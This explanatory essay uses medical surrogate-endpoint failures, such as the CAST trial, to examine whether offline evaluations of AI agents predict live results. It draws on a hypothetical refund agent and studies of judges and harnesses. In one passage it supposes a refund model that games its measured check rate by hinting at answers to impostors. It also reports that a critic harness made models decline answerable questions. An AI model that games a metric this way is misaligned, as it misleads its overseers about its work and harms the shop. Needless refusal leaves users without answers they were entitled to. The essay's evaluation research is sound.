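CardioExchange's *Too Much Emphasis on Door-to-Balloon Time?* (2013) quotes another explanation from Harlan Krumholz, a leader of the campaign for faster treatment. The number of patients having the procedure was growing rapidly, and the new patients might be harder to save. *Relation between door-to-balloon times and mortality after primary percutaneous coronary intervention* (Nallamothu, Normand and colleagues, 2015), which Krumholz co-wrote, tested this idea on 150,116 procedures at 423 hospitals. For an individual patient,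 each 10-minute reduction in door-to-balloon time was associated with 8% lower odds of dying in hospital. Over the same years, though, the number of patients grew by 55% and their underlying risk rose.

The median time in this study fell by 23 minutes between 2005 and 2011. Based on the patient-level estimate alone, that should have lowered mortality from 4.7% to about 3.9%, but risk-adjusted mortality rose to 5.3%. The difference suggests that the new patients were sicker in ways the adjustment missed. Faster treatment may also help less than estimated, because very unstable patients take longer to treat and are more likely to die anyway. The study is observational, so it can't fully separate these explanations.

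A national trend can also make a measure look more useful than it is. *The Korea Acute Myocardial Infarction Registry* reports that Korean hospitals cut the median time from 72 minutes in 2008 to 60 in 2018 while mortality fell, but part of the fall in deaths probably came from milder cases and more sensitive blood tests. Similarly, a shop that installs a better refund agent may see its losses rise because fraudsters start sending it more requests, or fall because they move to another shop.

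### The arrhythmia trial

In the hospital studies, a good score usually overstated the benefit. Some clinical trials had worse results, with treatments that improved an intermediate measure but killed patients. Researchers call a measure used in place of the outcome that matters a surrogate endpoint, and the best-known example of one failing is from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

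Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats, which are extra heartbeats out of rhythm. By the 1980s, studies had shown that survivors with many premature beats had a high risk of sudden death. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, and they reasoned that these drugs should prevent sudden deaths. According to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), they wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this basis, and many thought a trial would be unethical because it would deny some patients a drug they believed obviously worked.

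The trial began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987, with a target of 4,400, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, Veeva's copy of the registry entry. Patients had to have survived a heart attack and to have at least six premature heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while doctors recorded the heartbeat. By the end of March 1989, the drugs had suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these 1,727 went on to the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

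This design gave the surrogate every advantage, because the trial compared only patients in whom the drugs had already done what doctors wanted. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
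| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were about two and a half times as likely to die as patients on placebo, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Patients on the drugs were more likely to die than patients on placebo, and the investigators could not say why. Milder problems gave no warning, since the patients on the drugs did not faint more often, develop more heart failure or have more repeat heart attacks. In car crashes, by contrast, injuries and deaths largely share their causes. An agent's minor errors might share causes with its serious failures or might be unrelated to them, and an owner who tracks only the minor errors will not find out which.

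The trial continued with moricizine, the third drug. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. The investigators stopped that part of the trial too.

Later failures had other causes. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes a 1990 trial of sodium fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis after menopause. Fluoride raised the density of their spines by 35%, and denser bones usually break less easily. But the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. Density is evidently only part of what makes a bone strong. Torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug that Pfizer abandoned in 2006, had an identifiable side effect. It raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, but it also raised blood pressure, and more patients died with it than without it.

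### Four ways a surrogate can fail

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) sorts these failures by their causal structure. In the ideal case, the disease affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and the treatment acts only on the surrogate. The paper describes four departures from this ideal. For the refund agent, the disease is fraud, the treatment is a change to the agent, the surrogate is the share of tasks in which the model makes the identity check, and the outcome is money paid to impostors.

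| What goes wrong | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| The surrogate is not on the path from the disease to the outcome | The check compares details that anyone can find online. The model makes it more often, and impostors pass it just as easily. |
| The disease has several paths to the outcome, and the treatment blocks only the one through the surrogate | The model now stops every impostor who lacks the customer's details, but most losses come from thieves who have stolen them. |
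| The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate is insensitive to its effect | Engineers lock the refund tool. Losses fall, but the model skips the check as often as before. |
| The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease process | Longer identity conversations distract the model, and it more often sends an honest customer's refund to the wrong account. |

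In the first two rows, an improvement looks more valuable than it is, and in the third, a real improvement goes unnoticed. Only the fourth readily explains harm. If premature beats had been merely a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have been useless but should not have killed anyone, so the drugs in CAST must have had some other effect as well.

The last row also shows why the choice of outcome matters. A shop that counts only fraud would miss this loss even with perfect outcome data, because the money went to the wrong account, not to an impostor.

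### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice defined what a surrogate would have to do to replace the outcome in a trial. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let P(T | Z) mean the probability of each outcome given the treatment. A valid surrogate satisfies:

P(S | Z) = P(S) exactly when P(T | Z) = P(T)

In words, the treatment has no effect on the surrogate if and only if it has no effect on the outcome, so a test of one is also a test of the other. DeMets gives two conditions for this:

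P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The second condition requires only that the surrogate carry some information about the outcome, and premature beats easily met it. The first is much stricter because, once the surrogate's value is known, information about which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction. All of the treatment's effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate.

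In CAST, premature beats clearly failed the first condition as a measure. A drug had already suppressed these beats in every patient compared. Those who kept taking the drug had fewer premature beats than the placebo group but died more often, so their risk depended on the drug as well as on the beats.

The first condition also fails for the third version of the refund agent described earlier, which skipped fewer checks than the current version but lost more money. To estimate the loss from a skipped check, one still needs to know which version skipped it.

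Prentice's condition is hard to use because checking it requires outcome data from both treatments, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. Even with that data, a study that finds no treatment effect after adjusting for the surrogate may have been too small to detect one. The result also applies only to the treatments studied, because a new drug or model can affect the outcome through a path that the old one did not have.

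### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate measure can mislead even when better scores on it are associated with better outcomes in every group examined. In the extreme case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse despite this association.

Suppose the shop tries two versions of its agent on 100,000 refund requests each, with the same mix of customers:

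| | Requests | Wrongful refunds | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, check made | 90,000 | 18 | 2 |
| Old version, check skipped | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| **Old version, total** | **100,000** | **68** | **6.8** |
| New version, check made | 98,000 | 98 | 10 |
| New version, check skipped | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| **New version, total** | **100,000** | **118** | **11.8** |

The new version skips the check in 2% of requests, compared with 10% for the old version. In both versions, a request is far safer if the model makes the check. Yet the new version pays 118 impostors, while the old one pays 68.

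Perhaps the developer trained the new model to complete the check whenever it could, and the model learned to help customers pass. It accepts a birth date with one wrong digit, or hints that the email address ends in something else. Because the model makes more checks, testers who record only whether the check took place will see a clear improvement, even though each check is weaker.

The paradox can arise even if the check itself doesn't get weaker. With the third version, the model makes more checks overall, but fraudsters persuade it to skip the check.

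Testers could catch the first problem by checking whether the model accepts wrong answers, and the second by including persuasive fraudsters among the test customers. Both fixes are component tests, so the paradox doesn't justify measuring only outcomes. But someone has to think of the extra test, and outcome data often prompt them to.

### When surrogates are worth using

NIH notes that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol, both surrogates, also reduce strokes, heart attacks or early deaths. Blood sugar has a more complicated record. DeMets describes a trial that tested whether tight control of blood sugar would protect the eyesight of 1,441 people with diabetes. Early on, another surrogate, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, suggested that tight control was making things worse. But after an average of six years, the patients under tight control had lost less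 vision and needed less laser surgery. The investigators would have reached the wrong conclusion if they had trusted the early eye measurements and stopped the trial.

Waiting for outcomes can also do harm, which critics of surrogates sometimes understate. If a drug would save one patient in 100 and 50,000 people a year could take it, withholding it from them during a three-year trial would result in 1,500 preventable deaths. Regulators faced this problem during the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying before conventional trials could finish.

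Researchers could judge an AIDS drug sooner by counting CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, but the count was an imperfect guide. In a trial of two drugs in 467 patients, ddI raised the count more than ddC did after two months. But almost the same number of patients in each group developed AIDS or died, and slightly more died on ddI (100 against 88, a difference that may have been due to chance).

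Whether to act on a surrogate depends on how likely it is to be right and on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose a new drug either saves one patient in 100 or, like the drugs in CAST, causes 4.7 extra deaths per 100 patients. Giving it to everyone now is better than withholding it only if the chance that it works is above 4.7 / 5.7, or about 82%. If the possible harm were no larger than the benefit, any chance above 50% would be enough.

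The US Food and Drug Administration makes a similar distinction. It accepts a few well-established surrogates, such as blood pressure, as grounds for ordinary approval. For serious diseases, it can also grant accelerated approval on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. It can then require the company to confirm the benefit in a further trial and withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

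A shop can copy this arrangement cheaply. It can release a new refund agent based on component tests, give it 1% of requests, and return to the old version if complaints rise. A mistake then leads to a few wrongful refunds. The arrangement offers less protection against a leak of the customer database, which the shop cannot undo by switching back.

DeMets is stricter than the regulators. He accepts surrogates in early trials, where researchers are choosing a dose or looking for signs of activity, but thinks reliance on them should be minimal, partly because a surrogate that worked for one drug may fail for the next, even within the same class. Trial-level surrogacy, in which effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome across many different treatments, would be stronger evidence. A shop that has used one model for a year may know that fewer skipped checks meant fewer wrongful refunds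 with that model, but it has only that one case for predicting whether the same will be true of the next model.

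## Testing whether an offline score predicts results in use

A shop that has replaced its model once has only one case to learn from, but most software teams change their agents far more often. They reword instructions, add tools or switch models, and test many of these changes in an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new version. If the team also ran its pre-release test on both versions, each past change resembles a small clinical trial, with the pre-release score as the surrogate and the A/B result as the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works out how a team could use this record to decide which future changes to release without a live test.

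The offline effect of a change to an agent is the new version's score on the pre-release test minus the old version's. The online effect is the difference between the two versions in a live result, such as the share of customers whose problem is solved. The pre-release test may cover a single model response or a full run in a sandbox. In either case, all that matters here is whether its offline effects have predicted online effects.

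### Four claims about a test

People who call a test valid may mean any of four things:

| Level | Evidence for the refund agent's test |
|---|---|
| Output | The LLM judge and a human reviewer agree on whether a reply followed the refund policy. |
| Cross-system | Models that score higher on the test are also the ones people prefer. |
| Unit | Within one experiment, the version affects a customer's outcome only through the surrogate measured on that customer (Prentice's condition). |
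| Trial | Across many past changes, those that raised the test score more also improved the live result more. |

Developers usually check whether a judge agrees with a reviewer and whether a test ranks a weak model below a strong one. Neither check shows that a change is safe to release. The judge and reviewer can agree on every reply even when the rubric covers something that customers don't care about. A test that ranks the two models correctly still may not show which of two wordings of the same instructions works better.

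Unit-level surrogacy is hard to check here because the offline test uses invented tasks, while the live result comes from real customers. It is also unnecessary for trial-level surrogacy. Schultzberg proves with two small constructed examples that neither implies the other.

In one constructed example, every change raises the surrogate by 1 or 2 points and affects the outcome only through the surrogate. But the link between surrogate and outcome differs from change to change, so the outcome is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 point, however much the surrogate rose. The surrogate is a perfect Prentice surrogate in each experiment, but the effect on it in the next experiment doesn't help predict the effect on the outcome. In the other example, every change raises the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount, but through separate routes. The effect on the surrogate then predicts the effect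 on the outcome perfectly, even though Prentice's condition fails in every experiment.

A team therefore doesn't have to show that its score lies on the causal path to the live result, but it does need many past changes. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that under mild assumptions, almost any variable the treatment affects can match the treatment's average effect on the outcome if the variable is multiplied by the right number. A match in a single experiment is thus very weak evidence.

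### Removing the noise

Trial-level surrogacy has a simple summary. If S is a change's true offline effect and Y its true online effect, then across a group of comparable changes:

R² = Cov(S, Y)² / [Var(S) × Var(Y)]

A value of 1 means that offline effects predict online effects perfectly along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. But nobody observes the true effects. The offline test has a limited number of tasks and the A/B test a limited number of users, so both estimates contain noise, and noise weakens the visible relationship:

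visible R² = k₁ × k₂ × true R²

Here k₁ is the reliability of the measured offline effects, and k₂ is the reliability of the measured online effects. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from true differences between changes.

Schultzberg illustrates this with a customer-support agent. An LLM judge grades whether each reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy. The live result is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human and who don't come back within seven days. Across the team's 200 recorded changes, the true offline effects have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so k₁ is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The true online effects have a variance of 0.09 and noise adds another 0.09, so k₂ is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, which might lead the team to wrongly abandon a useful test.

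The team can correct for this by subtracting the noise variance from each measured variance. It knows the size of the noise from the standard errors of its own experiments. The covariance needs no correction as long as the offline and online errors are unrelated. In the example, the covariance is about 0.465, and its square is 0.216. Dividing that square by the product of the measured variances (5 × 0.18) gives a squared correlation of 0.24, while dividing it by the product of the corrected variances (4 × 0.09) gives 0.6.

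Errors in the offline score and the outcome can plausibly be unrelated when the offline test has its own tasks, but not when the judge grades the same live conversations that supply the outcome. In one simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98, although the true value was 0.6.

The correction also needs a lot of data. With 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as real variation in each measure, the corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17. Few teams will have live results for 200 comparable changes.

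### Ship, reject or test

To turn the relationship into a decision, Schultzberg assumes that true effects and measurement errors follow normal distributions. For a change with a measured offline effect of x points, the best prediction of its online effect in the example is then:

predicted online effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The average change in the record has an offline effect of 0.5 and an online effect of 0.05. The slope, 0.093, is the covariance divided by the variance of measured offline effects (0.465 / 5). The true online effect varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points, which gives the chance that a change brings no improvement:

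| Measured offline effect | Predicted online effect | Chance of no improvement | Decision at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5.00 | +0.47 | 1.5% | Ship |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | Ship (threshold) |
| +1.00 | +0.10 | 33% | Live test |
| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% | Reject (threshold) |

A team that accepts a 10% risk of error in either direction releases changes that score at least 2.94 points better, rejects those that score at least 3.02 points worse, and runs live tests on the rest. The team releases about 14% of changes and rejects 6% without a live test. Most of the changes released this way score well above the threshold, so only about 5% of them fail to help.

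Even with an R² of 0.6, four in five changes still need a live test. The offline score alone would be enough to decide only 3% of changes if R² were 0.3, and about 43% if it were 0.9. Halving the offline test's standard error lowers the threshold for shipping from 2.94 to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

These thresholds assume that the team knows the true relationship between the offline score and results in use. In simulations where the team had to estimate it from a record of 100 past changes, with a target error of 5%, one record in five led to a rule whose error exceeded the target. With 400 changes per record, about one in seventeen did.

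### When the judge treats the versions differently

The noise considered so far is random. An LLM judge can also make a systematic error.

Suppose 63% of the old version's replies are good and 65% of the new version's are, a true gain of 2 points. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from either version. It recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The pass rates it reports are:

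- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The measured effect is a loss of 0.25 points, and testing ten times as many tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. If the judge had recognised 90% of good replies from both versions, the measured gain would have been 1.7 points. This understates the true gain but has the right sign, and shrinking every change's effect by the same proportion does not change R².

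A judge's accuracy probably differs more between versions for some kinds of change than for others. Language models tend to favour their own text, so switching the agent's model could bias the comparison in a way that rewording its instructions would not. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs between versions by at most 3 points, a measured loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

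The fix is for people to grade some replies from both versions. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) study the general problem of combining many machine labels with a few true ones in *Predictions as Surrogates*. In the simplest method, the team takes the judge's average score over all replies and adds the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the replies that people graded. In the example, this adds 4.45 points to the old version and 6.70 to the new one, which restores the true gain of 2.

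The number of human grades still limits how precisely a team can measure the gain. With 500 human-graded replies per version, the corrected gain would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, nearly as large as the gain itself, even if the judge had scored an unlimited number of replies. Without the judge, the standard error would be 3.0 points. Reducing it to 0.6 with the judge would take about 5,000 human-graded replies per version.

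### Mixing unlike changes

A record of past changes is informative only if the next change resembles them. Suppose a team has made equal numbers of two kinds of change. Rewording the instructions lowers both the offline score and the live result by 3 units on average, and swapping the model raises both by 3. Within each kind, the two effects each have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, so R² is 0. Across all the changes, R² is 0.81. This combined figure reflects only the difference between model swaps and rewordings, so it would not help anyone choose between two rewordings.

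Schultzberg also simulates a less extreme case, in which R² is 0.72 for one kind of change, 0.02 for the other, and 0.27 for the two combined. When the rule based on the combined record was applied to the second kind, about 10.6% of the changes it shipped brought no improvement, against a target of 5%. A rule based on the second kind alone would have sent every change to a live test.

Schultzberg advises defining the kinds of change before looking at the results and never combining them. This is sound, but it leaves less data for each kind. A team with 200 past changes may have only 20 of the kind it is about to make. Even a single kind may contain a hidden subgroup. In another simulation, one change in five came from a group in which the score predicted results poorly. The estimated R² for the whole record was about right, but 26% of shipped changes failed to help, rather than the promised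 10%.

Teams also tend to run live tests only on changes that did well offline, so most records cover a narrower range of scores. This can make the relationship look weaker. It can also make the relationship look perfect, because the correction for noise can subtract more noise than the data contain, and the usual fix for that impossible result gives an R² of 1. A team can correct for the selection if it knows exactly what rule it used, which is unlikely if the rule was someone's judgment.

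### Random audits

Once a team ships high-scoring changes without live tests and tests only those with middling scores, it stops learning whether a high score still predicts good results in use. If a high score is wrong, the bad change goes directly to customers.

Developers will try to raise the offline score, and some ways of raising it do nothing for customers. Schultzberg simulates a team that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, offline gains beyond 2 points make the live result worse. The team still ships about 19 changes per period, but 31% of them now fail to help. A statistical monitor of the remaining live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

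The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that would have shipped without one. The sample has to be random because the changes that look doubtful to the team may not be typical of the rest. In the support example, shipped changes should improve the live result by 0.38 points on average, so an average well below that across several of these audits is a warning. When the simulated team audited 40% of its shipped changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began.

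Auditing 40% of changes need not add much work, because the team can release each change as planned and keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison. Auditing some rejected changes would also show whether the team was rejecting good ones. The right audit rate is still unknown.

### A test on real headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a media site that ran thousands of experiments showing visitors different headlines for the same article. The analysis covers 183 headline changes. An LLM judge rated each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to draw a click. The live result was the share of visitors who clicked.

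The corrected R² was 0.023. Both effects were measured fairly precisely, so noise should have lowered the true R² by only about a third and can't explain such a low figure. The calculated threshold for shipping was 134 points, but the largest possible improvement is 100, so every change went to a live test.

A weak relationship is not surprising, because the judge scored clarity while the outcome was clicks, and a headline that withholds information may well attract more clicks. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. There were also only 9 to 27 changes of each kind, too few to rule out a relationship within one kind. The exercise does show that the rule ships nothing when the score has little predictive value, which is a useful safeguard. But the only evidence that the rule ships the right changes when the score is good comes from simulations.

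### Evidence from deployed agents

The most favourable field evidence comes from Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers customers whose bank card has not arrived. LLM judges check its conversations for specific failures, such as posting a replacement card without collecting the full address. The team released about ten versions to real customers and compared each with a baseline that could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a person.

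Versions with fewer failures generally had more satisfied customers. The two best versions cut the average failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points, and satisfaction scores from a survey after each conversation rose by 37 points. Another version hardly changed either the failure rate or satisfaction. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human rose by 29 points, so the agent was not simply passing difficult cases to staff. Gupta and colleagues conclude that their offline tests reliably predict results in production.

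Ten versions are too few to support such a strong conclusion. If ten independent changes showed a correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.95. These versions also weren't independent, because later ones added to what earlier ones could do. The baseline couldn't look up a delivery or reissue a card, so almost any sensible test would have scored the later versions higher. The team also used the judges' scores to discard unpromising versions before release, so nobody knows how much customers would have liked them.

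Results from the bank's other agents show why a team shouldn't mix unlike changes. For an agent that helps customers with overdue loans, the failure rate fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For one that explains credit limits, two of the failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The agents had different judges and baselines, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a team that used the relationship between failure rate and satisfaction in one agent to predict satisfaction with the other would have been badly wrong.

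*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a similar association for a system that proposes strategies for a company to try in live experiments. A language model's overall ratings of the proposals had a correlation of 0.67 with the live results. A strategy that helped was rated higher than one that didn't about 87% of the time. The ratings are useful for deciding what to try first, but a company can't determine from a good ranking alone how high a rating must be before it can skip the experiment.

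Results from GitHub Copilot, which suggests edits as programmers type, are less encouraging. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) compared five offline benchmarks with live results for 20 candidate versions developed in two phases. None of the correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. One correlation changed sign. In the first phase, candidates that more often declined to suggest an edit had slightly more of their suggested text accepted and kept, but in the second they had slightly less.

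Their most promising benchmark used a judge to predict which suggestions programmers would accept or reject. Candidates that scored better on it tended to have fewer suggestions dismissed in both phases (rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.45), but the plausible range for the second phase ran from −0.92 to +0.34. Another benchmark was misleading. Candidates that scored higher on it had more suggestions accepted but also more dismissed, probably because they made more suggestions.

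These results are too limited to show that the benchmarks are useless, because each phase had at most ten usable experiments and the live measurements were noisy. For example, in the two experiments on the final model, the margin of error for dismissals was 10 to 12 percentage points. By Schultzberg's argument, noise this large would hide much of a real relationship, and Gong and colleagues did not correct for it. They claim only that the correlations suggest ideas for further study.

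The same two experiments show another limit of offline scores. When the team replaced only the model, programmers dismissed 12% more suggestions than before. When it replaced the model and also changed how the editor handled and displayed suggestions, they dismissed 10% fewer. Both differences are only just statistically significant. But because both experiments used the same new model, no score for the model alone could have predicted both results.

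The field evidence suggests that offline scores can identify large improvements, such as giving an agent the tools it lacked. There is much less evidence that they can separate helpful from harmful ones among the small changes that make up most of a team's work.

### When the live result is the misleading one

So far the live experiment has been the standard for judging the offline score. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that the two can disagree even with unlimited data, because users change what they ask for.

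In Li's example, users ask a model to draft emails, and a draft succeeds if they can use it. An old model and a new one both succeed on 90% of routine emails. On difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. But the new model's routine drafts are so good that most of its users go on to ask for a difficult email, while most users of the old model ask for another routine one. Over two rounds, the old model's average success rate is about 87% and the new one's is 81%. The new model therefore loses the A/B test, even though it does at least as well as the old one on both kinds of email.

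Li gives a condition that guarantees the two methods agree on which model is better. The offline difference, measured on the requests that the old model receives, must be at least as large as the share of requests that shifts from one type to another, multiplied by the gap between the new model's best and worst success rates. In the second round of the example, about 78% of requests shift and the gap is 20 points, so the offline difference would have to be at least about 15.6 points. It is only 4.4 points, so a team would know to separate routine requests from difficult ones before relying on either ranking.

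The refund agent could have the same problem. If improving the agent leads customers to bring it complicated disputes instead of phoning the shop, its success rate may fall. Reporting results separately for each type of request would reveal this.

### Rare harms

The discussion above covers average benefits that a team can measure in every experiment. The shop may also want to know whether its test score predicts wrongful refunds. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 wrongful refunds per 10,000 tasks requires 235,000 tasks per version. Live tests of 200 changes, with two versions each, would therefore require 94 million tasks, or more than 250 years of requests at 1,000 a day.

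Smaller experiments would be too noisy to solve the problem. With 10,000 tasks per version, the difference in wrongful refunds would have a standard error of about 1.4 per 10,000. If the true effects of the changes had a standard deviation of 0.3 per 10,000, only about 4% of the variation in measured effects would come from real differences between the changes. Even with a perfectly precise offline test, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as less than 0.03. That is about the same as the Upworthy result, where the low figure was not due to noise. Subtracting the noise variance would not help much, because with 200 changes, chance alone would shift the estimate of the true variance by about twice the true variance itself.

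The decision rule is also wrong for rare harms, because it limits the chance that a change makes things worse without considering how much worse. This is reasonable for customer satisfaction, where most mistakes near the threshold are small and the gains from other changes outweigh them. But a single leak of the customer database could outweigh every improvement the shop ever shipped, so the shop needs to know how bad the worst outcome could be. The assumption of normal distributions is also least reliable for extreme results.

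The shop also cannot use a live test whenever the score is inconclusive. Both an A/B test and a random audit of a possible database leak expose real customers to the leak.

The method also assumes that the next change will behave like past ones. This assumption is less reliable when attackers, such as fraudsters, look for weaknesses in the new version.

Li notes that some AI companies now replay past conversations from real use with a candidate model to forecast how it will behave. The shop could replay a million old refund requests without putting any customer at risk, and find behaviour too rare to appear in a small test. But the fraudsters in those conversations were responding to the old model and can't adapt to the new one. A replay can show how often the new model skips the identity check in conversations like these, but the amount of money the shop would lose also depends on the rest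 of the system and on what the fraudsters do next.

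## The same model in another harness or among other agents

The simplest way to score a whole agent is to multiply the scores of its parts, but real agents rarely meet the conditions for this. When researchers run one model in several harnesses, they often get safety results that they could not have predicted from any score for the model alone.

### The product rule

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent must get all of them right, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. Then:

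P(task succeeds) = pⁿ

With p = 0.98 and n = 20, the result is about 0.67, so a model that gets 98% of steps right would fail about a third of 20-step tasks. To succeed in 95% of them, it would have to get 99.74% of steps right.

The result changes a great deal if mistakes are connected, or if the harness does something about them:

| Arrangement (98% of steps right at the first attempt) | Tasks in which all 20 steps succeed |
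|---|---|
| Mistakes are independent | 67% |
| All mistakes fall in the same 2% of tasks | 98% |
| No task contains more than one mistake | 60% |
| The harness retries each failed step once, and the attempts are independent | 99% |
| The harness retries once, but half the mistakes recur | 82% |
| A verifier catches and fixes 90% of mistakes | 96% |
| The same verifier also spoils 2.5% of correct steps | 58% |

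Mistakes cluster when some tasks are much harder than others. At one extreme, the model completely misunderstands 2% of tasks and makes no mistakes in the rest. At the other extreme, each mistake ruins a different task. Without retries or a verifier, a step score of 98% can therefore go with any task success rate from 60% to 98%.

Although clustered failures make a chain of steps more reliable, they make a set of safeguards less reliable. Suppose a wrongful refund goes out only if the model skips the identity check and a separate fraud filter misses the request. If each safeguard fails independently on 2% of impostors, both fail on 0.04%. If the same persuasive impostors defeat both, both fail on 2%, which is fifty times as many.

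Retries work only if the harness can tell that a step has failed. In some tasks, such as long-range planning, steps can't be checked quickly, so early errors compound in later steps, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. Retries also help attackers. If an identity check stops 98% of an impostor's attempts, and the attempts are independent, one who tries 20 times gets through about a third of the time. A lock after three failures, like the one on the utility's billing line described earlier, reduces this to 6%.

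A verifier can do more harm than good because most steps are already correct. With 98% of steps right, a verifier that wrongly "fixes" even a small share of them can introduce more errors than it catches. An experiment with a critic agent shows a similar effect.

### One model in four arrangements

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models from early 2026, alone and in three simple harnesses. The tests used four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and refusing the right requests. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting and scoring 60,112 responses.

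| Arrangement | How it works | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | One call to the model | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and continues after each tool call | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers | 68.6% |

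Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe response in every 14. The other two harnesses scored within 2 points of the model alone, a difference Gringras had decided in advance was too small to matter.

The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents with real tools. The model called a tool in only about 24% of the runs for which Gringras had data. The harness called the model again only after a tool call, so in the other runs ReAct was a single call with different instructions.

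The critic's small average effect combines a 4.1-point gain in truthfulness with a 7.6-point loss on the bias benchmark. Some passages in that benchmark don't contain enough information to answer the question, and the right response is to say so. With the critic, accuracy on these passages rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on passages that did contain the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic apparently made the models less likely to give answers that the passages contained, much like a verifier that spoils correct steps.

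Map-reduce failed partly because it lost information. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the parts of a question almost never received the list of options, though the final call did. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions per model. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. A refund agent could lose information in the same way. A call whose only instruction is to refund $60 on an order may never receive the message that the customer failed verification.

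The form of the question also affected the scores. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the bias score from 94.3% to 99.2%, truthfulness from 79.3% to 85.0%, and resistance to sycophancy from 33.7% to 53.3%, but it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 9.2 points. Some of these differences may come from the scoring method rather than the models' behaviour, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones.

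Scoring errors can also look like harness effects. In a side test of commercial and open-source agent frameworks, Gringras's scoring program extracted a capital letter as the answer, so it counted the "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" as a choice. One framework tended to produce full sentences and another single letters, so the error inflated the gap between them to 48 points. After the correction, the gap was 15 points.

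### How a small average hides a large interaction

Gringras also calculated that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in the results, the choice of model 1.5% and the choice of harness 0.5%.

The last figure is small partly because each response is either safe or unsafe, so it does not show that harnesses hardly matter. About 74% of responses are safe, so the variance of individual results is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance of the four averages in the table above is about 0.0009, less than 0.5% of that. A harness can therefore explain almost none of the variation and still cause one extra unsafe response in 14, as with the hospital treatments.

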